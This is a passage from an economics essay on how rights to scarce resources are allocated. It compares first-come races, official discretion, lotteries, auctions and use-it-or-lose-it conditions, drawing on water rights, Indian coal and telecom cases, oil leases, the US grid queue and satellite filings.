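The economist Douglas Allen disputes part of this account in a reply also titled *Right on Time* (Allen 2020), arguing that a longer race is not necessarily a more expensive one. He writes that under any first-come rule, dissipation is complete "at the margin", whether the contest takes six minutes or ten years, meaning that the last person who finds it worthwhile to compete gains nothing. Others may still gain, and the total loss depends on how much people's costs differ.

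A queue for underpriced concert tickets shows the difference. Suppose a ticket is worth $60 more than its price, and people must queue for six hours to get one. Someone who values her time at $10 an hour gives up $60 worth of time and gains nothing, while someone who values his at $4 an hour gives up $24 worth and gains $36. If everyone valued their time at $10 an hour, the queue would use up the entire benefit.

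The plot example supports Allen's point about timing. Suppose a claimant could secure the plot with 5 worth of work and then wait for the best moment to invest the 200. A right worth 34 today was worth 5 about 24 years ago, so equal racers would have claimed it then. With interest, the 5 they spent would now amount to 34. The cheaper claim would have moved the race earlier and saved nothing. An early award reduces the loss only if fewer people can compete at that stage, which is Lueck's argument about differences between claimants.

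Allen also thinks that giving a right to the wrong person matters less than Oliar and Stern suggest, because that person can sell it. Ford, for example, could have bought Selden's patent. Allen thinks the real problem is the cost of defining, enforcing and trading the right. Oliar and Stern also mention sales, but warn that delay and negotiation can make sales expensive, and that the prospect of selling encourages people to claim things they cannot use.

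Allen's strongest point concerns how much claimants spend, but what they spend it on also matters. Oliar and Stern compare a rule that gives farmland to the best-dressed person at City Hall with one that gives it to whoever starts to cultivate it. Fine clothes do nothing for the land, whereas a farmer would have had to cultivate it anyway. Two races can therefore cost the competitors the same amount but benefit society very differently. Even a useful requirement can cause waste, though, because the winner has to meet it faster than anyone else.

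Economists disagree about how much waste homesteading caused. From 1862 the United States gave public land to settlers who lived on it and farmed it, and some 270 million acres passed into private hands. Anderson and Hill (1990), in *The Race for Property Rights*, criticised the policy for causing a wasteful rush. In work that Lueck and Miceli cite, Allen argued that the losses from racing were small, and that rapid settlement helped the government secure its claim to western land and reduced the cost of defending it. If so, a settler who arrived too early to make a good living may still have been useful to the government. The timing model leaves out this benefit because it includes only the farm's yield.

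### First-come water rights in the American West

Water law is evidence for a more favourable view of first possession. In much of the eastern United States, people who own land beside a river share the right to use its water. The drier western states adopted prior appropriation, under which the first person to divert water and put it to use gains a right to a specific amount. In a dry year, holders of earlier rights take their full amount before holders of later rights receive any. Leonard and Libecap (2016), in *Economic Analysis of Property Rights*, report that prior appropriation replaced shared rights across about 1.8 million square miles within 40 years. They take the speed of the change as a sign that its benefits were large.

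Leonard and Libecap argue in *The Economics of First Possession Rights to a Heterogeneous Resource* that each claim had the benefit of revealing something about the stream to later settlers. Haddock's farmers generally know what the western plot will yield, but early irrigators did not know which places were best for diverting a stream. A settler could claim a site immediately or wait and learn from other people's choices, at the risk of losing the best remaining sites. Leonard and Libecap conclude that there was no basis for rent dissipation, even in a rush, as long as people could discover the features that mattered and others respected their claims.

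Secure rights also supported investment. Leonard and Libecap (2019), in *Collective Action by Contract*, assembled data on more than 7,000 water rights in Colorado. They explain that prior appropriation protected irrigators against later claims and gave each one a definite quantity of water. Irrigators with different needs could then contract to build shared dams and canals. Private irrigators built much of the West's irrigation system.

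These findings weaken the general claim that first possession wastes everything it allocates. They apply best where searching produces useful knowledge and others can see the results, so the case for a race is weaker when everyone already knows what the prize is or when competitors keep their discoveries secret. Haddock accepts a similar exception for inventions, because nobody can auction an idea before someone has thought of it.

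The water rush still led to serious mistakes. Settlers could see how much water a stream carried, but not how much it would carry in a drought. Leonard and Libecap find that settlers overestimated the flow, claimed too much water and built too much infrastructure. The rights remained in force after the mistake became clear and still affect who owns water in the West.

### Harm to people outside the race

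The basic model assumes that claiming a resource harms nothing else. Lueck and Miceli state this assumption, but it fails in an example they give later, where diverting water can damage the stream it comes from. The timing equations leave out this damage because the claimant does not bear it.

This omission matters because the worst result in the basic model is a surplus of zero, since nobody knowingly spends more on a claim than it is worth, but damage to other people has no such limit. Suppose developing the plot costs 200, of which 20 pays for a precaution, and skipping the precaution causes 50 worth of damage to the neighbours. A careless claimant spends only 180 and can break even when the plot yields 9 a year. Careful claimants have to wait until it yields 10, about three and a half years later, and by then a careless claimant has taken the plot.

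The others must then skip the precaution too or give up. If they are equally careless, the winner breaks even and the neighbours lose 50, so racers and neighbours together would have been better off if the plot had stayed empty. The cost advantage that preserved part of the surplus in Lueck's analysis now helps whoever takes the least care. A secure owner might also skip the precaution, since the damage falls on somebody else, but taking it would cost the owner only 20, while a racer who took it would lose the whole claim. A company that cuts short a safety test to launch a product first may face the same pressure.

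The law could make claimants pay for the damage they cause. The careless claimant's total cost would then be 230, so the careful claimants, whose cost is only 200, would win, but they would still arrive 15.7 years too early.

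## What changes when the state grants leases, holds auctions or draws lots?

If the state decides who gets a resource, nobody gains by claiming it too early. Applicants still compete by trying to influence the official who chooses, buying entries in a lottery, or offering the state money at an auction. These methods differ in how much of the applicants' spending is wasted and in who ends up with the resource.

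### When officials choose

Suppose an official will award a licence worth V to one of n identical applicants. The applicants no longer need to be fast, so they hire consultants, lobbyists and former officials instead. In a simple model of this contest, an applicant's chance of winning equals its share of all the money spent on persuasion. Each applicant keeps spending until another dollar would raise its expected winnings by only a dollar, so each spends V(n − 1)/n².

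Two applicants would therefore spend $25 each on the $100 licence, five would spend $16 each, and ten would spend $9 each. The total rises from $50 to $80 to $90, so lobbying, like racing, uses up more of the rent as more people compete. Bribes are a partial exception because the official receives the money, but people will spend money to obtain a post that brings in bribes.

The company that wins by lobbying may be a poor producer. The economist Palda counts the difference between its production costs and those of a more efficient rival as a further loss. He suggests that professional lobbyists can reduce this loss, because an efficient company that is bad at politics can hire them.

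India's coal policy gave officials this kind of choice. From 1993 a government committee awarded coal deposits, known as blocks, to companies that wanted coal for their own steel, cement or power plants. The companies did not bid, and the government did not advertise blocks until September 2005. At one three-day meeting in 2006, the committee heard presentations from 165 companies about four blocks. Its minutes did not compare the applicants or explain why the winners were better, and the committee applied different criteria from one meeting to the next. Most companies that received blocks did not yet have a working plant to use the coal in.

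The state of Maharashtra argued in court that the companies' customers gained little from the cheap coal. Import prices set the price of steel in India and competition set the price of cement, so a company with its own coal could charge as much as one without. In August 2014 India's Supreme Court ruled that the allocations from all 36 of the committee's meetings were arbitrary and illegal, and a month later it cancelled nearly all of them. The minutes show that companies had plenty of opportunity to influence the committee, but they don't show how much the companies spent doing so.

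### How officials can control a queue

Officials can favour some applicants even in a first-come queue with a fixed price, which seems to leave them nothing to decide. India's telecom department used such a queue for mobile licences, charging a fee set in 2001. Justice Singhvi (2012), in *Union Of India & Ors vs Centre For*, described how the telecom minister did this.

On 24 September 2007 the department announced that it would accept applications until 1 October. It had received 232 by 25 September. Another 343 arrived by the deadline, 267 of them on the last day. In November the minister moved the cut-off date back to 25 September, which excluded all 343, but the department did not announce this until 10 January 2008.

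The minister also changed what counted as being first, from when a company applied to how quickly it met the conditions of a provisional offer, which required bank drafts and guarantees. On the afternoon of 10 January, the department gave applicants 45 minutes to collect their offers from its headquarters. The court found that some companies had known about the change and prepared their bank documents in advance. Applicants accepted 120 offers that day and met the conditions for 78 of them. Some companies that had applied in 2004 or 2006 fell behind others that had applied in August or September 2007.

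The licences were worth much more than the fee. Unitech, a property company, paid 16.5 billion rupees for its licences. The Norwegian company Telenor then paid 61.2 billion rupees for 60% of Unitech's telecom business. The court regarded such deals as a way to cash in on the licences, while the companies described them as raising new capital. Even if all of Telenor's money stayed in the business, the price implies the business was worth about 41 billion rupees before the investment, or two and a half times the fee.

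In February 2012 the Supreme Court cancelled the 122 licences issued under this procedure and ordered an auction. Singhvi wrote that a first-come rule depends partly on chance and favours anyone who can find out what the government is about to give away. The minister had rejected an auction as unfair to newcomers, since existing operators had received their airwaves without a separate charge. The court did not accept this as a reason to keep the 2001 price.

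Krishnaswamy argues in *The Supreme Court on 2G* that the court sacrificed sound legal reasoning in the 2G case. Later in 2012 the court advised that the constitution does not require auctions for every natural resource. A trial court acquitted the minister of criminal charges in 2017, and prosecutors appealed.

### Lotteries

An honest lottery avoids the rush and the lobbying, but people will keep entering as long as the chance of winning is worth more than the cost of an entry. If a licence is worth $1 million and an entry costs $1,000, up to 1,000 people will enter, together spending up to the full value of the licence. The state receives this money if the $1,000 is a fee, but almost all of it is wasted if it pays for preparing documents.

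The United States adopted lotteries for mobile telephone licences because it had too many licences to award by other means. Since 1927, companies that wanted to use the airwaves had argued their cases at hearings before a federal commission, which judged them by the "public interest". Hazlett (1998), in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, calls this process wasteful and highly political. In the early 1980s the Federal Communications Commission had to award two mobile licences in each of 734 local markets. It held hearings for the licences in the first 30 markets and awarded the other 1,408 by lottery between 1984 and 1989.

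The commission required every applicant to show that it had the money and technical ability to build a network. "Application mills" produced the engineering plans and financial documents for thousands of new companies. The commission received nearly 400,000 applications, or about 280 for every licence. Citing earlier work with Robert Michaels, Hazlett estimates that applicants wasted between $500 million and $1 billion, or $1,250 to $2,500 per application. The Treasury lost several times as much by giving the licences away, but that money went to the winners.

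The qualification test made the lottery more expensive without keeping speculators out, because applicants could pass it by buying documents. Those who lost had paid for plans that nobody would use. A test that only a capable company could pass would have reduced the number of entries.

Entering the federal lottery for oil leases was much cheaper. The lottery was part of an onshore leasing programme that covered more than 146 million acres in 1983, according to Haspel's *Drilling for Dollars*. *Information Asymmetry, Trade, and Drilling* (Brehm and Lewis, 2021) studies 10,762 leases that the Bureau of Land Management offered in Wyoming from 1975 to 1978. Entrants had about a week to post a card and a $10 fee, and the bureau then drew a winner and two runners-up. The typical parcel covered about a square mile and attracted around 600 entries, so the fees came to about $6,000. The winner got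 the right to drill for ten years, for an annual rent of $1 an acre and usually a 12.5% royalty on any production.

Only 6% of the winners were companies. The others were individuals, who typically lacked the money and expertise to drill and often hoped to sell the lease at a profit. More than 30% of the leases that individuals won changed hands within a year, and about three-quarters eventually did.

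If resale worked perfectly, it would not matter who won, because the lease would end up with whoever could make the best use of it. Brehm and Lewis tested this with 1,800 leases for which the bureau had drawn the names of one company and two individuals. The company had a one-in-three chance of coming first for each parcel, however good the land was. Comparing all leases won by companies with all those won by individuals could not have tested this, because individuals made up a larger share of the entrants for the most promising parcels.

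Brehm and Lewis found no significant difference in drilling or production between leases won by companies and leases won by individuals on land far from existing oil wells. This is consistent with effective resale, although drilling was so rare that they could have missed a small difference. Close to a producing well, leases won by individuals were nearly twice as likely to lead to drilling as those won by companies.

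Brehm and Lewis attribute this result to the neighbouring producer's private knowledge. The neighbour has learned from its own wells how much oil the next parcel probably contains. If it offers to buy the lease, the owner can infer that the parcel is valuable and demand a higher price. An owner that is an oil company can hold out because it could drill the parcel itself, but an individual owner is more likely to accept. Some companies therefore failed to agree a sale with the better-informed neighbour and then did not drill either.

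The oil lottery also attracted swindlers. According to an article from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, filing services charged people to enter them in draws, and some people lost their life savings. Other operators won worthless leases, divided them into 40-acre pieces and sold them to buyers who trusted anything that came from the federal government. The bureau replaced the lottery with auctions in 1987.

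### Why an auction wastes less

Applicants at an auction compete by offering money, and the seller can spend what the winner pays, whereas no one can reuse the effort that goes into racing or the time that goes into lobbying.

The plot from the previous section is worth 34 today to a secure owner who can develop it for 200, and about 24 to a rival who would have to spend 250. In an open auction, the rival stops bidding at about 24, so the state receives about 24 and the winner keeps about 10. When the same two people raced for the plot, the winner kept 28 and the other 6 was lost because development began too early. The auction winner has a secure title, so they can wait until the best date to develop the plot. The loser pays only the cost of preparing a bid.

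However, an auction does not discourage harm to other people. The careless claimant from the previous section, who could develop the plot for only 180, would value it at about 41 and so could outbid a careful rival. To prevent this, the state would have to inspect bidders' precautions or make the winner pay for any harm. An auction of licences to train AI models would have the same problem, since a developer that spent less on safety testing could afford a higher bid.

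### What auctions have achieved

Some of the best evidence on auctions comes from Texas, where the method of leasing state-owned oil and gas depends on when the state sold the land above it. If the state sold the land by 1931, the current landowner negotiates a lease with an oil company and shares the proceeds equally with the state. If the state sold the land after 1973, or still owns it, the state auctions the lease by sealed bid. Nobody involved in those sales could have known which parcels would be valuable for shale drilling decades later.

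In *Relinquishing Riches*, Covert and Sweeney (2022) could therefore treat the choice of method as nearly random. They compared 1,061 negotiated leases with 454 auctioned ones, all signed between 2004 and 2016. To keep geology and market conditions similar, they compared leases in the same ten-mile square that were signed at about the same time.

In the main comparison, auctioned leases brought in about 70% more up front, or $185,000 more for an average-sized lease. They also produced roughly 40% more oil and gas. With royalties included, an auction would have earned the seller about $341,000 more per lease.

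The higher output suggests that auctions did more than move money from oil companies to sellers. Some companies won a larger share of auctions than of negotiations, but this does not fully explain the results, because even the same company paid more and produced more on leases it won at auction than on those it negotiated. Covert and Sweeney conclude that auctions were better at matching parcels with companies that could use them well.

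Covert and Sweeney also checked whether auctions simply left more of the poor parcels without a lease. Forty percent of the parcels offered at auction attracted no acceptable bid at first, but the state often offered these again. At almost any time, companies held leases on about the same proportion of both kinds of land. When they included parcels that nobody had leased, Covert and Sweeney found that auctions still raised more money, but the difference in output was smaller and less certain.

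This study compares auctions with private negotiation, not with a race or a committee's decision. The landowners did all the work of negotiating but kept only half the proceeds, so they had less reason to look for the best offer. Auctions do not necessarily do better in every market. Covert points out in an article from his business school, Chicago Booth, that working out what a lease is worth costs money. The company that would value the lease most may therefore decide not to bid.

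The US Congress did not authorise auctions for the airwaves until 1993, although Leo Herzel, then a student, had proposed them in 1951 and the economist Ronald Coase had made a fuller case in 1959. Hazlett argues that politicians and regulators resisted auctions because they wanted to keep their influence over broadcasters. The constitution limited their power to control programmes directly, but they could give a broadcaster a free licence in return for promises to serve the public interest. When Congress did authorise auctions, it exempted radio and television stations and renewals of existing licences.

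The first auction, in July 1994, sold ten national licences for $617 million in five days. By April 1996 total sales had passed $20 billion, but the government did not collect all of this money. The commission had let small businesses pay in instalments, and some winners of an auction that ended in May 1996 declared bankruptcy. A state that lets bidders pay later may give the licence to the most optimistic bidder instead of the one who can use it best.

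High bids don't prove that an auction has served the public, because a government can raise bids by promising the winner a monopoly, at the expense of the winner's future customers. *A Welfare Analysis of Spectrum Allocation Policies* observes that economists nonetheless often called the German and British spectrum auctions successful because they raised so much money.

Auctions can also raise too little money. Martin, Pesendorfer and Shannon (2025), in *Underbidding for Oil and Gas Tracts*, found that companies in New Mexico systematically bid less than the tracts' later results justified, and that their decisions about whether to bid were correlated. An auction cannot transfer much of the surplus to the state if bidders face little competition or coordinate with one another.

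### Selling a deposit that nobody has found

Auctions are harder to run when nobody knows what the land contains. Companies bidding for an oil lease are all estimating the value of the same hidden deposit, and each may have information that would change the others' estimates. The highest bidder is often the one that overestimated the deposit most, so experienced companies bid cautiously. Compiani, Haile and Sant'Anna (2019) study this problem in American offshore auctions in *Common Values, Unobserved Heterogeneity, and Endogenous Entry*.

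Bidders have even more reason for caution when a rival knows more than they do. Covert and Sweeney cite research by Kenneth Hendricks and Robert Porter on auctions in the Gulf of Mexico, which found that the government captured nearly all the expected surplus when bidders were equally well informed, but considerably less when some knew more than others.

The American mining industry objects that auctions discourage exploration. Suppose one parcel in a hundred contains a deposit worth $10 million after mining costs, and exploring each parcel costs $50,000. An explorer will spend $5 million on average to find one deposit, so the search is worthwhile. But if the state then auctions the deposit, and several companies know what it contains, the price will approach $10 million. The explorer would have to pay that price too and could not recover the $5 million already spent, so an explorer who expects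 such an auction will not start searching.

The state could pay for exploration, or auction parcels before anyone explores them, as it does offshore. These auctions work best when bidders have surveys or nearby wells to guide them. Without that information, one prospector's hunch may be the only reason to think a parcel is worth anything.

Many mining codes therefore give the first applicant the right to explore unknown ground, but invite bids for known deposits. The use of the American oil lottery also depended on how much people knew about the land. Brehm and Lewis explain that the bureau used it only for parcels at least a mile from known production, where an earlier lease had lapsed with no known output. The state had less to lose by giving such land away, because most of it turned out to be worth little. Only 3% of the Wyoming leases produced oil within 12 years.

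India moved away from this division in 2015. Before then, the first applicant generally had priority for a prospecting licence, and a successful prospector had a preferential right to the mining lease. A law passed that year required auctions for mining leases and for licences that combined prospecting with mining. Companies could still explore under a non-exclusive permit, but the permit gave them no right to mine what they found.

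In 2023 Parliament added an exploration licence for 29 critical and deep-lying minerals. Its holder receives a share of what the eventual mining company pays at auction. In the example above, the explorer would need at least half of the $10 million to cover its search costs. The reform suggests that lawmakers thought the 2015 rules had attracted too little private exploration, but it does not show how much those rules affected exploration. Metal prices were also low in 2015, which would have discouraged exploration under any rule.

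To sell a right well, the state must be able to describe what the buyer will get, and several bidders must know enough to value it. Officials who choose the holder themselves need similar information. India's coal committee tried to match the amount of coal in each block to a company's needs, even though technical advisers warned in 2005 that some of the estimates were based on very few boreholes. When nobody knows whether a resource exists or what it is worth, the state can instead offer a right to search for it and specify beforehand what a successful explorer will receive.

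## Do use-it-or-lose-it conditions stop speculation, or restart the race?

A diligence condition takes a right away from a holder who leaves it idle. Its effect depends on what the holder must do to keep the right. Some conditions make idle holding expensive, while others start a new race to finish something before a deadline.

### Why people hold rights they do not use

Waiting is sometimes the best decision. Suppose a gas well costs $10 million to drill and the gas is worth $11 million at today's price. Next year it will be worth either $16 million or $6 million, with equal odds. A company that drills now makes $1 million. A company that waits will drill only if the price rises, so it has an even chance of making $6 million, which is worth about $2.8 million today at 8% interest. Economists call the extra $1.8 million the option value of waiting. Oil companies in Texas seem to take it into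 account. Ryan Kellogg found that they drilled less when prices became harder to predict, according to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of economic research.

This kind of delay usually harms nobody, and it may save the company from spending $10 million on $6 million worth of gas.

Other holders plan to sell the right rather than use it. They do little harm if they sell promptly to whoever can use it best, but more if they ask too high a price or are hard to find, because the right then goes unused when someone else could be using it.

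A company may also hold a right so that a competitor can't use it. Suppose a town has one working quarry, which earns $100,000 a year, and one unused deposit. If a rival opened the deposit, each quarry would earn $40,000. The existing quarry's owner gains $60,000 a year by keeping the deposit idle, while the rival would pay at most $40,000 a year for it. If the deposit stays idle, the town's builders pay more for stone. Charging for the right won't solve this problem by itself, because the company that wants to block production can outbid the one that wants to produce.

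### Four remedies

The gold camps imposed a work duty, which stopped miners from holding a hundred claims at once. If the work has to lead to production, a duty can also stop a company from holding a claim to block a rival. But holders tend to do the cheapest work that counts, and they do it when it is due, even if waiting would make more sense.

A rising holding fee lets the holder decide when to dig. Suppose a speculator expects to gain $500 a year from holding a claim, and the fee starts at $200 and rises by $100 a year. The speculator gives up the claim in the fifth year, when the fee reaches $600. A mining company that expects to gain $2,000 a year can keep its claim for much longer without digging early. Like an auction, the fee also raises money for the state. The annual fee on American mining claims rises only with inflation, so holders never face this choice. The existing quarry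 in the example would keep paying until the fee passed $60,000. A rival earning $40,000 could not afford that fee either, so the fee would have to apply only to idle deposits.

A surrender rule requires the holder of a large area to give part of it back at set times, for example half after four years and half of the remainder after eight. Holders choose which part to return, so they keep the ground they think is best and release ground in which a newcomer may see more promise. They don't have to finish any work by those dates. The rule doesn't work for a right that the holder cannot divide, such as a single licence.

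The last remedy combines milestones with a deposit, which the holder loses by falling behind or dropping out. The choice of milestone matters because a company can show that it has land and money without rushing, but a fixed date for starting production pressures it to rush the work.

### Shale leases and the rush to drill

*Drilling Deadlines and Oil and Gas Development* (Herrnstadt, Kellogg and Lewis, 2024) examines the effect of production deadlines in gas leases in Louisiana's Haynesville Shale. A company pays the landowner a fee at signing and then a royalty, usually 25% of revenue. The company typically has three years to start a well. If it does, it keeps the lease for as long as the well produces gas. Otherwise the lease ends.

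Herrnstadt and colleagues divided the field into 1,226 units of about a square mile, and compared the date of each unit's first well with the date its first lease was due to expire. Drilling rose sharply just before the expiry date. Many leases let the company pay for two more years. In units where the first lease to expire had this option, the spike before the original expiry date was smaller, and a larger one came two years later. Companies signed the most leases in early 2008, when the gas price peaked, but drilling peaked about two years later, shortly before many leases were due to expire.

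Many of these companies seem to have drilled mainly to keep the land. One well was enough to hold a whole unit, which has room for several, and 74% of the units with any drilling had only one. In a smaller sample of 73 units, Herrnstadt and colleagues estimate that first wells earned an average profit of $1.18 million when no leases were about to expire, but only $0.24 million when leases on more than a tenth of the unit's land were about to expire. They estimate that 37% of those latter wells lost money.

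Royalties delay drilling and a deadline speeds it up again, so the deadline may be less wasteful than it looks. Suppose a well costs $10 million and will produce $12 million worth of gas. After paying a 25% royalty, the company has $9 million left, so it won't drill, even though the gas is worth more than the well. Herrnstadt and colleagues used their model to simulate four kinds of lease and measured the surplus after tax.

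| Lease | Chance of drilling within five years | Average surplus per unit |
|---|---|---|
| No royalty, no deadline | 40% | $5.63 million |
| No royalty, five-year deadline | 61% | $5.49 million |
| 25% royalty, no deadline | 22% | $4.66 million |
| 25% royalty, five-year deadline | 42% | $4.73 million |

Without a royalty, the deadline makes companies drill too soon. With a royalty, it brings the amount of drilling in the first five years almost back to the ideal, but it recovers only 7.3% of the surplus that the royalty destroys. Companies still drill too many wells just before the deadline, and the deadline affects only the first well in each unit. The royalty also leads companies to spend less on fracturing the rock, and the deadline does not change that. In a version of the model with one well per lease and no choice about fracturing spending, the deadline recovers 42.6% of the lost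 surplus.

A deadline can benefit the landowner, who receives royalties only if somebody drills. It brings some of this income forward, and if the company does nothing, the landowner can lease the land again and collect another signing fee. However, a lease with a deadline is worth less to the company, so the landowner has to accept a smaller fee at the start. *The Economics of Time-Limited Development Options* (Herrnstadt, Kellogg and Lewis, 2020), an earlier version of the research, concluded that deadlines can raise both the landowner's income and the total surplus. In the main model of the 2024 version, however, a five-year deadline reduces the landowner's expected income from $2.39 million to $2.31 million, because the signing fee falls and fewer companies accept the lease. Income rises only in the simpler model, from $1.14 million to $1.15 million.

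Landowners may have other reasons to want a deadline. If a lease costs the owner $100,000 a year in inconvenience, a five-year deadline raises the lease's total value to the owner by 6.6% in the simpler version, compared with 0.7% without that cost.

These figures exclude harm to other people. The wells drilled just before expiry had normal costs and output, so companies do not seem to have skimped on them, but Herrnstadt and colleagues did not study accidents. With a 25% royalty, the deadline adds about $70,000 of surplus per unit and raises the chance of drilling within five years by about 20 percentage points. That gain would disappear if each well the deadline brought forward caused about $350,000 in expected damage, which is small compared with the $10 million cost of a well.

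A deadline also makes caution more expensive. Suppose a lease is worth $3 million, and the company finds a fault that will take a month to repair. Normally the delay costs $100,000 in rent for idle equipment. In the last month of the lease, it could also cost the company the $3 million lease. The Haynesville leases reduce this pressure because the company only has to start drilling by the deadline and can often buy more time.

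### The queue for the American grid

A developer who wants to connect a power plant to the American grid must ask the grid operator to study whether the plant would overload existing lines and which upgrades the developer would have to pay for. Under the old federal rules, operators studied requests one at a time, in the order they arrived.

A place in this queue was cheap, and an early one could be valuable. Requesting a connection was also the only good way to find out what it would cost, so developers often made requests at several sites, knowing they would not build at every one. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) found that these rules encouraged speculative requests from developers who were not ready to build. When these developers dropped out, the operator might have to redo the studies for projects behind them, which caused delays and could raise the cost of connecting.

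By the end of 2022, more than 10,000 requests to connect to the grid were waiting, for over 2,000 gigawatts (GW) of capacity. That was more than the capacity of all the country's existing power plants, according to the law firm Pierce Atwood's guide, *FERC Makes Meaningful Revisions to Interconnection Process with Order No. 2023*. Operators finished 68% of that year's studies late. Of the capacity that developers requested between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was operating by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75%, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures reported by the American Public Power Association.

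A developer that withdraws an interconnection request was not necessarily speculating. It may have applied in good faith and given up after learning that the upgrades cost too much, though its withdrawal can still delay other applicants. Public Interest Organizations' *Initial Comments of Public Interest Orgs on Interconnection Rules* (2022) supported reform but argued that fears of an epidemic of speculative requests were exaggerated.

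In July 2023 FERC issued Order 2023, which replaced "first come, first served" with "first ready, first served". Grid operators now open a filing window at least once a year and study the requests as a group. Law360's *Generator Utility Challenges After FERC Connection Revamp* explains that every request in the group has equal priority. Operators must also publish maps of where the grid is congested, so developers have less need to file a request just to learn the cost of connecting.

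According to FERC's *Explainer Interconnection Final Rule 2023-A*, developers must show that they are ready by controlling 90% of their site when they apply and all of it by the time they sign up for the final study. They also pay a study deposit of up to $250,000 and further deposits that eventually reach 20% of estimated upgrade costs. Advanced Energy United's *Unpacking FERC Order No. 2023’s Implications for Interconnection Reform* notes that FERC dropped a proposal for other, non-financial proof of readiness after objections.

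The penalty for withdrawing rises at each stage. A developer facing $10 million of upgrades could lose $500,000 by leaving during a restudy, $1 million during the final study and $2 million after signing a connection agreement. The money helps pay for new studies and the extra costs the withdrawal imposes on others in the group. FERC waives the penalty if the withdrawal has no material effect on others, or if the developer's upgrade costs rose sharply and unexpectedly. The penalty thus reflects the harm a late withdrawal does to other developers and gives a developer with a doubtful project a reason to leave early.

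The queue has since shrunk. Berkeley Lab counted nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023 and 2,061 GW at the end of 2025. *Queues Are Healing* (2026), by Interconnection.fyi, a company that tracks connection requests, puts the total at 1,919 GW in June 2026. S&P Global's *US Interconnection Queues See Natural Gas Surge as Renewables’ Share Declines* (2026) puts it at 1,740 GW for the same month and reports that more than 22% of this capacity had a connection agreement.

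Developers are also leaving the queue sooner. Interconnection.fyi reports that projects withdrawn in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 21 months, compared with 35 months in 2025 and 40 in 2024. It credits Order 2023, but part of the fall may be because developers withdrew a record amount of capacity in 2025, which probably left fewer old projects to withdraw in 2026.

The order is only one reason for the shorter queue. In July 2025 Congress brought forward the end of tax credits for renewable energy. Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)* says the change probably contributed to the large withdrawals later that year. The same law also led developers who could still meet its deadlines for starting construction to speed up their projects, according to the *Solar Market Insight Report 2025 Year in Review* from SEIA, the solar industry's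 trade association.

The regional evidence is also mixed. Wilson (2026), in *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW*, reports that California's queue fell from 363 GW in 2023 to 182 GW in 2026, while the queue for the main Texas grid, which is outside FERC's jurisdiction, grew from 245 GW to 421 GW. But demand from data centres is also growing fast in Texas, and queues also grew in two large regions that follow FERC's rules. Berkeley Lab considers it too early to judge the full effects of the reforms.

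The steepest fall was at PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states. Wilson puts its queue at 424 GW in 2023 and 31 GW in June 2026, but PJM had stopped accepting new requests in 2022 and later made developers already in the queue apply again. Developers had to supply a signed agreement, two deposits, proof of site control and technical data before the first new filing window closed on 27 April 2026 (Nestel, *Cycle 01 Application Reminders*, 2026). PJM received 811 applications for 220 GW (PJM, 2026). In August, it announced that 715 of them, with more than 200 GW of capacity, had qualified for study (PJM, *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle*, 2026).

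Developers still requested a great deal of capacity under the new rules, but every applicant had to commit land and money. PJM expects to finish studying the group within one to two years. Nobody yet knows how many of these plants will be built. Berkeley Lab finds that more than 40% of projects have historically withdrawn after signing a connection agreement.

### Satellites that exist only on paper

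The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, coordinates the radio frequencies that satellites use. An operator's government files the plans for a satellite network, and an earlier filing generally has priority over a later one. A country can therefore reserve frequencies for satellites that nobody has built, a practice known as "paper filing".

In the last week of December 2025, China filed plans for about 203,000 satellites. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reports that two constellations, CTC-1 and CTC-2, account for 96,714 each. Both came from the Institute of Radio Spectrum Utilization and Technological Innovation, which was registered only on 30 December, according to Hill's *Weekly Wrap*. The ITU released the records in January 2026. GPS Daily's *China outlines mega constellations in ITU satellite filings* reports that several countries have submitted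 plans for more than 100,000 satellites.

The ITU tries to limit paper filings by setting deployment milestones. According to IEEE ComSoc's *China ITU filing to put ~200K satellites in low earth orbit*, an operator must launch its first satellite within seven years of filing and the whole constellation within 14. Advanced Television's *China wants 200,000 satellites* (2026) gives the intermediate deadlines. The following timetable applies these rules to CTC-1 and CTC-2.

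| Deadline | Required | Satellites in the two constellations |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2032 | First satellite | 1 in each |
| End of 2034 | 10% | About 19,300 |
| End of 2037 | 50% | About 96,700 |
| End of 2039 | 100% | 193,428 |

These milestones require very little at first and a great deal later. China can keep its place until late 2034 with one satellite in each constellation. An operator that had launched only the required 10% by then would have to launch about 77,000 more in the next three years, or about 70 a day.

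Observers disagree about China's intentions. Grey (2026), in *The 200,000-Satellite Filing*, argues that the numbers are too large to be a near-term plan. Altagrove's *China with recent ITU filings for 200,000 satellites calls for greater transparency* calls the filing a commitment rather than speculation, and points to new Chinese factories that can each make 1,000 satellites a year, but supplying 70 satellites a day would take about 26 such factories. A more plausible explanation comes from an expert quoted by GPS Daily, who says that China may not launch every satellite it has listed, but that the filing leaves room for later growth. The filing therefore gives China an option that other operators may have to plan around for years.

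The penalty for missing a milestone affects how much operators will rush. Advanced Television reports that the rights expire, while SatNews (2026) predicts a significant reduction. The ITU's 2019 rule reduces the rights. An operator that misses the 10% milestone may keep a constellation ten times the number of satellites it has launched, so one with 1,000 satellites in orbit would keep room for 10,000. This forced partial surrender creates less pressure than losing everything. But each extra satellite launched before the deadline still preserves room for ten, so operators have a strong reason to launch quickly into orbits that are already becoming crowded.

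### A test for diligence conditions

One way to judge a condition is to imagine that the holder discovers a serious fault a month before the deadline. The condition is safe if the holder can keep the right by showing readiness or by paying, because that leaves time to fix the fault. But if the holder must finish on time to keep the right, they have a reason to hide or ignore the fault, which makes the condition risky.

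Site control, deposits, holding fees and paid extensions all pass this test. A drilling deadline with no extension fails it, as would an AI training licence that lapsed unless the developer completed a training run by a certain date. The satellite milestones also fail, although their gradual penalty makes them less severe. A hard deadline may still be reasonable where rushing can harm only the holder.

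A condition can pass the test and still be ineffective. A readiness requirement has to be hard to fake, unlike the paperwork in the American mobile licence lotteries. Exclusive control of a site is a good requirement because two developers cannot both have it. Payments deter people hoping to resell, but a company that profits from blocking a rival may gladly pay. For such companies, the law could limit how many idle rights one firm may hold, or make it give some up.

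## When do permit systems shut out newcomers?

A permit system can end a race and still leave the same companies in control for decades. This tends to happen when existing users get their rights for free, when licences never expire, or when approval costs more than a small firm can afford.

### Three routes to lock-in

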